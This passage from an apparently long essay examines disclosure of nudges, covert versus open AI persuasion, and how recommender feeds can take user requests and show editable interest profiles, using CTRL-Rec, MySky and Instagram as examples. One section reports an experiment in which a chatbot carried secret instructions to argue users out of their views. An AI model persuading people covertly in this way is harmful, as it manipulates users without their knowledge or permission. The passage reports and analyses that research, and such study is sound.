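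The researchers separated effects on behaviour, meaning what people chose, from effects on perceptions, reactions and intentions, such as whether people trusted the source or felt that it restricted their freedom. Their statistical model allowed for results from the same publication to resemble each other. Disclosure made nudges slightly more effective, by 0.12 standard deviations. It had no detectable effect on the other outcomes, so there was no sign that it made people feel more respected.

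The behavioural estimate changes a good deal depending on which studies are included and how bias is corrected for, and an earlier draft of the analysis reported no difference.

| Analysis of behavioural effects | Effect of disclosure (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.23 |
| Online studies | 0.13 | 0.01 to 0.26 |
| Laboratory studies | 0.01 | −0.12 to 0.14 |
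| Field studies | 0.02 | −0.08 to 0.12 |
| Preregistered | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.13 |
| Not preregistered | 0.16 | 0.00 to 0.32 |
| Corrected for small-study bias (PET) | −0.09 | −0.27 to 0.08 |
| Corrected for small-study bias (PEESE) | −0.04 | −0.13 to 0.06 |
| Corrected with a selection model | 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.63 |

The first two corrections (PET and PEESE) estimate what a perfectly precise study would find, given that small studies tended to report larger effects. The selection model corrects for journals favouring statistically significant results. These methods lead to different conclusions about whether disclosure has any effect. Bruns and colleagues also analysed separately the studies that included a group with no nudge, and found that disclosed and undisclosed nudges worked about equally well.

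They then looked for moderators, features of a study that might make the effect larger or smaller. The effect was clearly positive in online studies, in studies of nudges that change the structure of a decision (0.16), and in studies on topics categorised as "other" (0.23). However, the differences between categories were not statistically significant, so these results don't show, for example, that disclosure works better online than in a laboratory. The "other" category also includes studies in which the disclosure asked participants to help the researchers, and such a request is likely to increase compliance for reasons unrelated to openness.

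Of the 117 effects in this evidence, 103 come from defaults, a kind of nudge where an option takes effect unless a person changes it. Only two field studies qualified, both about food. A preselected box on an online form has little in common with a feed that reorders itself every evening, so we can infer little about feeds from these findings.

### What participants understood

In *Transparency and nudging*, a critique in *Behavioural Public Policy*, Michaelsen (2024) agrees that disclosure rarely weakens nudges. Among studies of defaults with real stakes, he found one exception, in which disclosure cut the share of people who donated part of a 50-cent bonus from 62% to 50%. But he doubts that most experiments compared people who knew about a nudge with people who didn't.

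Many participants who received a disclosure did not take it in. In several studies, only about half or fewer could correctly answer a simple multiple-choice question about it. Some participants who received no disclosure noticed the nudge anyway. In one study, 71% of students spotted a default that nobody had pointed out to them, and most recognised it as an attempt to influence them. People with and without a disclosure may therefore have known similar things about the nudge, which would help explain why they behaved similarly.

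A disclosure can also work as a second nudge. Researchers usually set the default themselves, and the nudged choice often benefits them, for example by getting participants to answer extra questions without pay. One disclosure told people that accepting the default would guarantee that "we will be able to accomplish our research objectives". Many participants came from online panels where researchers approve their work and payment, so they had a reason to comply. The stakes were also usually low, and people may not mind a disclosed default that costs them fifty cents but react differently to one that affects their pension.

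Michaelsen and three colleagues studied how disclosure affects opinions of the choice architect in a 2021 registered report, a format in which a journal accepts a study's plan before the researchers collect data. According to Michaelsen's summary, telling people about a default in advance did not change their opinion of whoever had set it, but people who learned about it only afterwards thought worse of them. Steffel, Williams and Pogacar had also found that opinions fell after late disclosure.

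This is also one of the studies in which many participants failed the comprehension questions, so some people may have kept their good opinion because they never understood what the researchers were telling them. The people who found out afterwards had also lost the chance to act on the information, which may be part of what they resented. The study is therefore weaker evidence for the conclusion a company might draw from it, that it should tell people early because early disclosure does it no harm and late discovery harms its reputation.

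If better studies confirm that disclosure leaves nudges as strong as before, officials could be honest about nudges without weakening them. But a warning that changes nobody's behaviour may not protect anyone from unwanted influence. Unchanged behaviour could also mean that people agreed with the nudge. Michaelsen suspects that the effect of disclosure depends largely on whether the nudged choice fits a person's values, but few experiments have tested this.

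### Is hidden influence stronger?

The idea that influence works best when hidden also shapes fears about AI assistants, which could slip arguments into conversations about other things. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot to test how well this works. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. Then they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

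On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert campaign moved support by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction. The researchers could not distinguish this from zero, but they detected a very small effect (0.034 standard deviations) on a more sensitive three-question scale. The open conversation moved support by 21 points (0.36 standard deviations on the scale).

Covert persuasion failed partly because the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to attempt it. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the topic, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics to discuss. Still, 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Lack of exposure does not fully explain the failure, because even for people who heard the chatbot's argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard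 deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings heard the argument more often, but it did not change their views more. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

The experiment therefore did not compare the same argument with and without disclosure. The open conversation was longer, stayed on one subject and came just before the questions, so part of its effect might have faded within days. A separate test in the study suggests that these differences matter. When Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably, opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift was 0.101 three weeks later. Guaranteeing that the conversation took place seems to have made a large difference.

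Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the assumption that influence is powerful because it is hidden. Participants rated the open chatbot as far more intent on persuading them than a chatbot discussing autumn, and it changed their minds anyway. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also found strong effects from direct conversation, in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. Telling people that a machine wrote a message may not help them much either. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which such labels did not change how persuasive policy messages were, although most participants believed the labels.

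None of this makes hidden influence harmless. Participants with the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so some of them noticed something. Velez and colleagues point out that effects as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. They also deliberately gave the chatbot cautious instructions and did not train it to persuade, so a determined company might have a larger effect. And a person can object to hidden influence because it takes a decision away from her, even if she doesn't believe that it usually works.

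The findings also apply much less to feeds, because a feed chooses the subject of every item, while a chatbot usually has to wait for the user to raise one. Ruth's feed could show her watercolours tonight without her raising the subject, and she would have no way to tell how unusual that was.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. This helps explain why someone might accept a strong open influence and refuse a weaker hidden one. But people can't always inspect the reasons they are openly given. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's advantage in persuasion to delivering large amounts of information quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. Ruth might be happy for an assistant to argue with her about how she spends her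 evenings, but want it to go slowly enough for her to check what it says.

### Telling, understanding and permission

Being told about an influence, understanding it and permitting it are three different things. In the experiments on nudges, many participants who saw a disclosure could not say what it meant. People can also understand an influence without permitting it. If Ruth's feed displayed a notice saying "We are showing you painting videos because an art shop pays us to interest you in painting", she would understand what was happening but would not have agreed to it. If the notice came with no way to refuse, she could only put up with the influence or stop using the feed.

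People can also permit an influence without wanting to hear about each use of it. Bovens gives the example of someone who chooses a partner partly because the partner will nudge them, or who takes a job with an openly paternalistic company. They have little reason to complain if the partner arranges the fridge, or the company arranges the food counter, to favour healthy options. Ruth could likewise ask her sister to get her out of the house more. Her sister would not need to explain the plan behind every invitation, and doing so might spoil the evening.

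For respecting people's preferences about how their preferences may be changed, permission matters most, because only permission settles whether a person accepts a particular influence. Being told about the influence and understanding it matter mainly because permission means little without them. If Ruth agrees to "a more personal experience" without knowing that the system will infer when she is lonely, she has not agreed to let it use her loneliness.

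The research on defaults is also a reason for care in how companies obtain permission. A company could switch an influence on for everyone, disclose it and offer a way to turn it off. If disclosed defaults work about as well as hidden ones, many people would leave it on, whether they approved, misunderstood the notice or never got round to changing it. Leaving it on would be poor evidence of permission, which is one reason the choice between opt-in and opt-out rules matters so much in law.

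In public policy, collective permission may substitute for individual permission. Schmidt, in *The Power to Nudge*, argues that government nudges need not subject people to someone else's will if the nudges are suitably transparent and democratically controlled. Citizens can then vote out officials who abuse the power. Users of a feed have no comparable vote, so the company running it has a stronger reason to ask each of them for permission.

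Researchers know much more about which influences work than about which ones people would allow. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, observe that most studies of AI persuasion expose people to a message and measure how far their attitudes change, without asking whether they consider the approach legitimate.

### People who nudge themselves

A person can meet all three conditions by setting up a nudge for herself. *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect* (Reijula and Hertwig, 2020) proposes that governments teach people how nudges work so that they can use them on themselves. A self-nudger needs to understand how something in her surroundings affects her behaviour and know a practical way to change it. Someone who eats too much chocolate spread can keep it in the fridge, where it hardens, so she has to wait before spreading it.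 She knows about the influence because she created it, she understands why it works, and nobody else had to guess whether she would agree.

People can nudge themselves by turning off notifications, making their screen grey so that bright icons attract them less, installing an ad blocker, or replacing a social media home page with a news site. They can also put their phone in another room while they make breakfast. They decide how hard these nudges are to reverse, from a reminder on the fridge that is easy to ignore to getting rid of a tempting option altogether. Removing an option would no longer count as a nudge if a government did it, but people may impose stricter limits on themselves than others may impose on them.

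People who nudge themselves may still make choices without a good reason. Bovens notes that when he rearranges his fridge to lose weight, he picks the carrots because they are in front, which is not a reason to prefer carrots. He has freely chosen to make himself act less than freely. He sees little to object to in this, which suggests that permission can make an influence acceptable even when it bypasses a person's reasoning. He adds that such tricks work best when people half forget that they set them up. Ruth could therefore reasonably ask a system to influence her and not to keep reminding her that it is doing so.

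Reijula and Hertwig acknowledge that their examples are illustrations that nobody has tested as policies. The closest evidence they describe comes from interviews with people who subscribed to a box of organic food instead of shopping every day. Most thought ordering ahead helped them buy what they had intended, but this is only their own impression. Self-nudging also takes effort, and people still have to decide which of their conflicting desires to support. Somebody who manages every hour with milestones and rewards may lose the spontaneity that made her free time worthwhile.

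Ruth's larger problem is that she controls her phone but not the feed. Muting the app's notifications and keeping it off her home screen might reduce how much reality TV she watches, but it wouldn't get the feed to show her painting lessons. For that, she needs the company to accept an instruction about what it recommends and to act on it. If it did, the feed would resemble the partner in Bovens's example, because it would choose each video without consulting her but would work towards a change she had asked for.

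## Silent adaptation and manual adjustment compared

A company can follow an instruction like Ruth's only if it includes the instruction in the calculation that orders her videos. In most feeds, that calculation depends almost entirely on what people do, and the company repeats it every time they open the app.

### How a feed adapts without asking

Willison (2026) describes a simple example, the For You feed on Bluesky, a social network that lets anyone publish a feed for other users. About 72,000 people use the feed. It finds people who liked the same posts as a user and recommends other posts that those people are liking, without the user having to specify anything.

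Large platforms use more signals, but the loop is the same. Suppose Ruth opens the app on Monday evening. The app logs that she watched a dating clip to the end, liked it and skipped a cookery video. The company's model uses this record to update its predictions, and now gives a higher probability that she will finish the next dating clip. The new predictions change the ranking. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, write the usual ranking score as a weighted sum:

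score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(u, i)

Here u is the user and i is the item. Each fₖ is one signal, such as the probability that Ruth will like the video or comment on it, and wₖ is the weight the company gives that signal. By Tuesday the dating clips score higher, so more of them appear near the top. Ruth can react only to what she sees, so on Tuesday the app mostly logs her behaviour towards dating clips.

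The loop corrects some mistakes quickly. If Ruth gets bored with one presenter and starts skipping him, he will soon appear less often. Mistakes about things the feed doesn't show last much longer. The company's estimate of Ruth's interest in painting stays low for lack of evidence, although she has never turned a painting video down. Engineers can mix in unfamiliar videos to look for missed interests, but this only tests whether she watches them, and she might well skip a lesson she wishes she had the energy for.

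The loop also depends on what the company takes each signal to mean. In *A Bluesky feed for one*, Wiggins (2026) describes building a feed for himself with a model trained on his past likes. He learned from it that likes are often social gestures. Someone may like a friend's photo to be kind, without wanting more photos of that sort. Wiggins was both the engineer and the only user, so he knew why he had liked a post, while a company with millions of users has to guess.

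### Turning a written request into a ranking

Manual adjustment adds information that doesn't come from behaviour. Older controls, such as genre switches, cover only the categories that designers thought of. CTRL-Rec lets people write what they want in ordinary language, and adds one term to the score:

score(u, i, r) = base score(u, i) + w_control × v(u, i, r)

Here r is the request, v is an estimate of how satisfied the user would be with the item given that request, and w_control is the weight given to the request relative to everything else.

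Calculating v fast enough is difficult. A large language model could read Ruth's request and rate every video against it, but a platform with a billion videos would need a billion ratings each time anybody typed a request. Carroll and colleagues instead collected a language model's ratings in advance and trained a much faster system to imitate them. They used MovieLens, a public dataset of about 32 million ratings of some 87,000 films. One language model wrote a summary of each film, another generated requests that particular viewers might make, and a third rated how well randomly chosen films matched the requests. This produced 220,000 examples.

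Carroll and colleagues used the examples to train two embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. One model, f, produces a list for the user and the request, and the other, g, produces a list for the film. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the predicted match, v(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r)ᵀg(i). The company can prepare the film lists beforehand, so a new request needs only one run of f and some arithmetic. With ten million items and a thousand simultaneous requests, they estimate that this would be at least a hundred million times more efficient than having a language model rate everything directly.

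The speed lets a request affect the shortlist of candidates as well as the final ranking. If Ruth's shortlist contains five hundred reality clips and no painting videos, a system that only reorders the shortlist can't show her a painting video, whatever she writes. CTRL-Rec can search the whole catalogue for one.

Some of the invented requests expressed second-order preferences. "Aspirational" requests were for help learning to appreciate something, which comes close to a conative preference, and "changing" requests described moving from an old taste to a new one. Users could also set standing conditions, such as no political content after 8pm, as long as the system has the information to apply them. But in every case CTRL-Rec finds films that match the words of the request, and it doesn't check whether a person who asked to develop a taste for silent films has started to enjoy them.

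### How much weight a request needs

A small example shows how a request competes with engagement. Rescale the weights so that they add up to one, which doesn't affect the order of the videos:

score = (1 − w) × engagement + w × match to the request

Suppose Ruth asks for painting videos and the system compares one with a reality clip.

| | Engagement | Match | Score at w = 0.2 | Score at w = 0.35 |
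|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality clip | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Painting video | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Painting video, after its predicted engagement falls | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

The clip leads by 0.4 on engagement and the painting video leads by 0.8 on match, so Ruth's request changes the order only if w exceeds 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.8), or one third. At w = 0.2, the system includes her request in every score but still puts the clip first, and she would have no way to tell it from a system that ignored her request.

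At w = 0.35, the painting video ranks just above the reality clip, but the system is still silently adapting to Ruth's behaviour. Suppose she skips several painting videos over the next fortnight because she is tired or because they are badly taught, and the predicted engagement of the next one falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Its score drops to 0.51 and the reality clip returns to the top, though Ruth has not changed her request. To put the painting video back on top, she would now need to raise w above three sevenths, about 0.43. The formula cannot distinguish a loss of interest in painting from the habit she wrote the request to overcome.

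Carroll and colleagues mention other ways of combining the numbers. Multiplying engagement by match gives the clip 0.09 and the painting video 0.45, or 0.27 after its engagement falls, so the painting video would still rank above the clip at the end of the fortnight, as Ruth asked. However, multiplication would also lower the ranking of everything unrelated to painting, including her sister's holiday videos. A threshold could exclude any video with a match below 0.5 and order the rest by engagement. That would keep the clip out permanently, which suits someone who wants a firm rule but not someone who only wants a bit more painting.

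The value of w therefore determines how far Ruth's stated preference can override her behaviour. Platforms usually pick such weights through A/B tests, which compare how random groups of users respond to different versions. A company that kept whichever version held people's attention longest would tend to choose a low weight for requests like Ruth's, since she is asking for less of what she watches most. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could let users set the balance themselves.

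### What the tests of CTRL-Rec found

Carroll and colleagues first tested how far requests could move a feed in principle. They picked random pairs of MovieLens users and tried to turn one person's recommendations into the other's. In one version, they used only the best genre and decade filters they could find. In the other, a language model simulating the user could also write requests and revise them up to three times after seeing the results. Filters alone closed much of the gap. Adding written requests closed up to about 45% of the remaining distance when the two feeds started far apart, and about 30% when they started close together.

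The simulated user had two advantages over Ruth. It could see exactly which feed it was aiming for, and the researchers kept its most successful request. The target feeds were built from other people's engagement, so the test shows that requests can reach tastes already recorded in someone's engagement.

The researchers then recruited 19 users of Letterboxd, a film ratings platform. Each person looked for films for eight minutes with genre and decade filters and for another eight with the filters plus CTRL-Rec, in varying order. On seven-point scales, they found recommendations easier to control with CTRL-Rec (5.4 against 4.4), found it easier to express their preferences (6.2 against 3.2) and were more satisfied with the results (5.7 against 4.9). They didn't report significantly more effort. They had already seen 5% of the films CTRL-Rec recommended, compared with 15% for the filters alone.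 They marked similar shares as interesting, 16% and 14%, although a study of 19 people could easily miss a real difference.

These participants were mostly young film enthusiasts, some of them personal contacts of the research team, and an eight-minute session is too short to show whether the silent loop would slowly undo a request. The system also gave requests nearly all the weight. The researchers got better results when they ranked the films once by engagement and once by match to the request, then combined the two positions with a control weight of 0.995. The study therefore shows that people like a system that follows their requests closely, but it didn't test how they would react if their requests had only a small effect.

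### Controls that satisfy people without working

Some of the participants' satisfaction might have come just from having a text box. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues reported that people were more satisfied with a feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. One control was a slider labelled "popularity" that in fact shuffled the posts. When a feed did not behave as people expected, they often held themselves responsible. Ruth might likewise think she had worded her request badly.

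Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, tested the idea again with a larger sample and found a much smaller effect. They had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had no control, some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and some had a slider that supposedly did the same but showed a random portion of the feed. Others had a button that only swapped the first two threads. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about one point in the 2018 study. Follow-up experiments with 123 regular Twitter users also found only a small effect.

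Hsu and colleagues designed the experiment to find out why a fake control might please people. Participants who had a slider but left it alone were no happier than those without one, which counts against the idea that people value just having the option. The swap button didn't help noticeably, so the act of clicking probably doesn't explain the effect either. The small gains appeared among people who used a slider, which fits the idea that they expected it to improve the feed and judged the feed accordingly. Using the fake slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%.

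The working slider also made little difference, perhaps because people had little to gain from any control when they spent only a minute with a feed that wasn't their own. The experiment gives a reason to doubt that fake controls reliably produce large gains, but it doesn't show that people will see through a fake control on a feed they care about. Both studies show why a company can't prove that a control works by reporting that users like it. Showing that it works requires measuring whether the feed changes, and a Mozilla investigation cited by Carroll and colleagues found that YouTube's controls often had little effect.

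Hsu and colleagues think fake controls are rarely ethical but discuss possible exceptions. For example, someone with an eating disorder might keep asking for more dieting videos, and a platform might quietly ignore the request because it assumes she would endorse this to protect her health. If she had asked the platform in advance to ignore such requests, it would be following her instruction. But if it only guesses that she would agree, it has given her a false belief about how much control she has.

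### What people accept and what they choose

Surveys suggest that people like the results of personalization more than the means used to achieve them. For *Public attitudes towards algorithmic personalization and use of personal data online* (2021), Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 people in each of Germany, Great Britain and the United States in 2019. The table gives the percentage who found each practice acceptable.

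| | Germany | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized film or music recommendations | 77% | 84% | 88% |
| Personalized shopping recommendations | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Personalized search results | 63% | 60% | 71% |
| Use of data on videos watched | 44% | 52% | 62% |
| Use of likes and shares | 43% | 54% | 65% |
| Use of purchase history | 44% | 47% | 51% |

People's views also depended on what was being personalized. Most Germans and Britons objected to personalized news feeds on social media, while 62% of Americans accepted them. In Germany and Britain, 61% found personalized political advertising unacceptable, as did 51% in the United States. Attitudes hardly varied with political leaning.

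Between 64% and 75% of respondents rated personalized services as more acceptable, on average, than both the personal information and the behavioural data that go into them. Kozyreva and colleagues suggest two explanations for this "acceptability gap". People may value both privacy and convenience and have to trade one off against the other, or they may not realise that the services depend on the data. Only 12% of Britons and Americans had heard of recommender systems, and fewer than half of respondents in each country knew that AI orders social media feeds. If the second explanation is right, many of the people who accept silent adaptation don't understand what they are accepting. The answers also date from 2019, before most people had used an AI chatbot, and nobody asked respondents whether they would rather adjust a feed themselves.

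S. Shyam Sundar and Sampada Marathe compared those two methods in experiments published in 2010, using a news website that either tailored its content to readers or let readers tailor it themselves. Experienced "power users" rated the content more highly when they could customize it, while less experienced people preferred the site to tailor it for them. In a second experiment, the researchers told half the participants that the site might use their browsing information and the rest that it would not. The earlier pattern appeared in the first group but reversed in the second. So experienced users may want manual control partly to protect their privacy, and may be happy for a system to adapt silently once they trust it with their data.

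Slokom and Bellogin (2026, *Beyond Centralization*) ran a trial of a film recommender designed to work without collecting people's viewing histories. Each person's device trains a model on their own history and sends only changes to the model to a central server, a method called federated learning. The system adds random noise to these changes to make it harder to infer anyone's tastes from them. Participants could switch between standard personalization and a ranking in which 60% of the films came from diverse genres. They could also tell the system not to recommend a film again, or stop sharing model changes.

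Participants clicked on 65.37% of recommendations under the standard ranking and 62.07% under the varied one. They changed their settings 248 times, told the system at least 79 times not to recommend something, and rated their satisfaction with it 3.93 out of 5 on average. Slokom and Bellogin conclude that people prefer standard personalization when they can choose, but still want the option of variety.

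The trial, with 22 participants over 53 days and 1,867 recommendations, is much too small to settle this, and Slokom and Bellogin report no significance test. Even if half of the recommendations came from each ranking and every click were independent, the gap of 3.3 percentage points would be only about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Participants also picked the ranking themselves, so they may have been in a different mood when they asked for variety. Click rate also doesn't measure whether people value the setting, since somebody might click less often in the varied mode and still be glad to have turned it on.

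The settings changes are more informative because each one was deliberate. People made about 11 each on average, or one every five days, though a few enthusiasts may have made most of them. People who volunteer to test a recommender with controls are also more likely than most to use those controls.

### The case for silence and the case against it

The most obvious argument for silent adaptation is that it saves effort. *Proactive vs. reactive personalization*, a study of privacy settings, describes how asking people for their preferences before personalizing anything can spoil the experience with constant calls for action. Ruth opens the app to relax and would soon tire of filling in a form.

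People also can't describe everything they like. One Letterboxd participant said they understood "the vibe" of what they wanted but couldn't put it into a genre. Another found that she didn't want exactly what she had asked for, and saw some value in leaving her request vague. A feed that followed only written requests would limit people to what they already knew how to ask for. Carroll and colleagues accept that users will state only a small part of their preferences, so a system has to infer the rest from behaviour.

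Low use of settings doesn't show that people are content, though defenders of silent adaptation can cite it in their favor. Carroll and colleagues cite industry research finding that users rarely touch existing controls, and when Hsu and colleagues gave people a slider, only about 30% used it. In the follow-up experiments with regular Twitter users, however, between 60% and 67% did. Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds*, attribute much of the low use to poor usability. They built Pilot, which puts the controls inside a Bluesky feed so people can adjust it while they browse, and their user study suggests that it gave people a greater sense of agency. Hsu and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people who toured Facebook's settings changed few of them but appreciated learning that they were there.

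The argument against silent adaptation is that people's behaviour is poor evidence of what they endorse. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021) cites research by Delaney and Lades in which people reported that their desire to consume media often conflicted with their plans, and that they failed to resist it about three-quarters of the time. If that is typical, a system that learns from what people do in these conflicts will usually learn the desire they were trying to resist. It will then offer more of the same, giving them more occasions to fail. However, these are self-reports, and some people may have counted time they enjoyed as a failure.

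Errors in manual adjustment are also easier for a person to notice than errors in silent adaptation. If Ruth asks for painting videos and finds them dull, she knows what she asked for and can withdraw the request. If the system wrongly classifies her as uninterested in painting, nothing on her screen shows this. This is a reason to rely on people's instructions for large decisions about the direction of a feed, even if their behaviour is a better guide to the details.

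A system can then combine the two methods. Ruth's request could determine that painting has a place in her feed, while her viewing determines whether she gets watercolours or oils, and ten-minute lessons or one-minute ones. If she keeps skipping the lessons, the system could ask once whether she still wants them before lowering their rank. She would have to answer one question rather than constant calls for action, and skipping lessons on tired evenings would no longer cancel her request without her knowledge.

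### MySky, a feed with a visible ranking

MySky, a feed on Bluesky with more than 60,000 daily users, lets people see and change most of how it ranks posts. The computer scientist Jonathan Stray and the researcher Renée DiResta lead the project. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) shows its settings panel, which lays out the system's stages in order.

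Under "Sources", users decide how much of the feed comes from people they follow, posts those people liked, authors and topics they have liked before, and posts popular across the network. Raising one share lowers the others, so users have to decide what matters most. They can also choose how far back the feed looks. Under "Ranking", they set how much weight to give to predicted engagement and how much to constructive qualities such as reasoned argument, curiosity or respect. A final stage penalises repeated authors and topics.

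AT Protocol's *MySky* (September 2026) also describes a panel, "Why Am I Seeing This?", which shows where each post came from and how each part of the ranking affected its position. This comes close to Bovens's token interference transparency, because users can examine why they were shown a particular post.

MySky still has defaults, and they reflect its designers' values. Engagement and constructiveness start with equal weight, so people who never open the panel get a feed that favours constructive posts. The team chose this default partly to reduce hostility between political groups. DiResta and Kramer acknowledge that no algorithm is free of values. A user who dislikes the default can turn constructiveness down to get a more conventional feed. The number of daily users shows that people will use a feed like this, but not how many have moved a slider or know that the default favours certain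 posts.

If Ruth used MySky, she could reduce the share of posts from authors and topics she has liked before, so her past behaviour would have less influence on what she sees. She couldn't yet ask for posts about painting, but the team plans to add a language model that scores posts against a description in the user's own words, much as CTRL-Rec does for films. Bluesky is testing a similar idea in a separate app, Attie, which builds a feed from people's prompts and their activity across the web, according to MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app*.

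Other companies could adopt MySky's approach by building on its public code. Stray (2026), in *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*, invites them to "steal our algorithm". Running the whole system independently costs thousands of dollars a month, which is little for a large platform. But such a platform may not want to give users a slider that turns engagement down, since its revenue depends on their attention.

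Part of MySky's ranking adapts silently even though users can see every slider. Its engagement score comes from a model that predicts whether a particular user will like, reply to or share a post. A user can reduce the weight of that prediction and see how much it contributed to a post's position, but she can't see or correct what the model has learned about her. For that she would need something more like Meta's editable list of interests.

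## Seeing and correcting the interests a feed has inferred

Instagram shows users a list of their interests in plain English, with entries such as "Reality TV". The software that picks their videos doesn't store their tastes in that form, so Meta has to write the list separately and then make the software act on it.

### Why a profile is hard to read

Most recommenders store each user and each video as an embedding, a list of numbers like the ones in CTRL-Rec. Suppose a very simple recommender gives Ruth the numbers (3, 1), a dating show (2, 0) and a painting lesson (0, 4). The same multiplication as before gives the dating show a score of 6 (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) and the lesson a score of 4. The scores would also be 6 and 4 if Ruth were (−1, 3), the show (0, 2) and the lesson (−4, 0), so the first number need not measure Ruth's taste for dating shows. Training rewards only good predictions, so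 the system can settle on either version or on countless others, and no single number has to mean anything. Real embeddings are much longer, and Ruth would learn nothing from seeing one printed.

Researchers can try to translate the numbers afterwards. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026) treats each embedding as a mixture of recognisable habits. For users of MovieLens, the film-rating site, a language model summarises each person's viewing history, including their favourite genres and directors and what they seem to avoid. Given these summaries as positive and negative examples of a feature, a language model then produces a name, a description and a confidence score for it. The name is still a guess about what a group of viewers have in common, and editing it would not change anyone's recommendations.

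### Profiles that people can read and edit

The computer scientist Judy Kay has worked since the 1990s on "scrutable" user models, which let people examine and correct what a system has concluded about them. In 2022, Filip Radlinski, Krisztian Balog and three colleagues proposed that recommenders keep profiles in ordinary language. *Co-Authoring the Self* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the expected advantages: more transparency, the ability to review and change inferred preferences, and easier adaptation when someone's tastes shift a lot. With such a profile, Ruth could redirect her recommendations with one edit, instead of watching different things each evening until they outweighed two years of viewing.

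People also know things about their tastes that a recommender hasn't inferred. From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens asked members to guess how they would rate films they hadn't seen. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) finds that these guesses were closer to the ratings members later entered than the site's predictions were. The comparison covers only films that people went on to rate, and someone who has guessed four stars may be inclined to give four. It also doesn't address what people want to like, as distinct from what they will like.

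Guo and colleagues set two requirements for CLEAR, the system behind Instagram's list. Users must be able to read their profile and judge whether it is accurate (legibility), and editing the profile must measurably change their recommendations (steerability). A company could meet either requirement without the other, for example by showing Ruth an accurate list that has no effect on her feed.

Instagram calls the feature Your Algorithm. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, since updated) says it started with Reels, the app's short videos, in December 2025 and covered the whole app by June 2026. Users see a short summary of their inferred interests and a list of topics, and can ask for more or less of each topic or type in new ones. Hypebeast's *Instagram Launches “Your Algorithm” Controls for Reels* (2025) gives a sample summary: "Lately you've been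 into creativity, sports hype, fitness motivation, and skateboarding." An entry like "creativity" is vague, but Social Media Today reports that tapping an interest shows examples of the videos it covers.

### How CLEAR writes the list

The system selects some of the user's recent activity, covering many topics as well as the newest ones, and a language model reads it and proposes interests as short phrases. Language models can produce a plausible phrase that the user's activity barely supports, so a separate step, called grounding, looks for evidence in the user's history. The system turns the phrase into an embedding and finds videos the user watched whose embeddings are close to it. A second matcher compares the phrase with the content of the videos. For "dating shows", these searches would find the clips Ruth finished last week.

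CLEAR keeps an inferred interest only if at least three events in the user's history support it. If the same clips in Ruth's history support both "dating shows" and "reality romance", the system can treat the two interests as duplicates, at least for her. It then applies policy filters, ranks the remaining interests and displays some of them.

The evidence rule makes the list more accurate but less complete. Guo and colleagues compared profiles with reference versions written by a language model. With the rule, the share of interests in a profile that matched the reference rose from 69.9% to 77.4%, but the share of reference interests that appeared in the profile fell from 46.2% to 28.7%. Users can easily spot a false entry but may not notice a missing one.

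Cost also limits how complete the list can be. Meta trained a small language model for this task and tested it against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using interests that users had confirmed or supplied. About 81% of the small model's first ten suggestions matched those interests, slightly more than Gemini's, but the ten covered only 29% of those interests. Gemini did clearly better over the whole profile (0.71 against 0.55, where 1 is perfect), but in an older cost comparison it was about 216 times as expensive to run.

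The system stores the user's additions and removals in a separate record, which takes priority over anything it infers later. If a user removes "Reality TV" and then watches a dating show, the entry should not come back.

### Are the entries right?

Guo and colleagues asked 393 users to review the interests on their lists. The users rated 7,261 entries and judged about 88.5% accurate. Of the rejections, 41% were because users had viewed such content without being personally interested in it, 29% concerned passing interests, and 21% concerned topics that didn't interest them at all. Nearly 5% of the entries were therefore there because people had watched something they didn't care about, which is the mistake one would expect from Brown's twelve-second pause.

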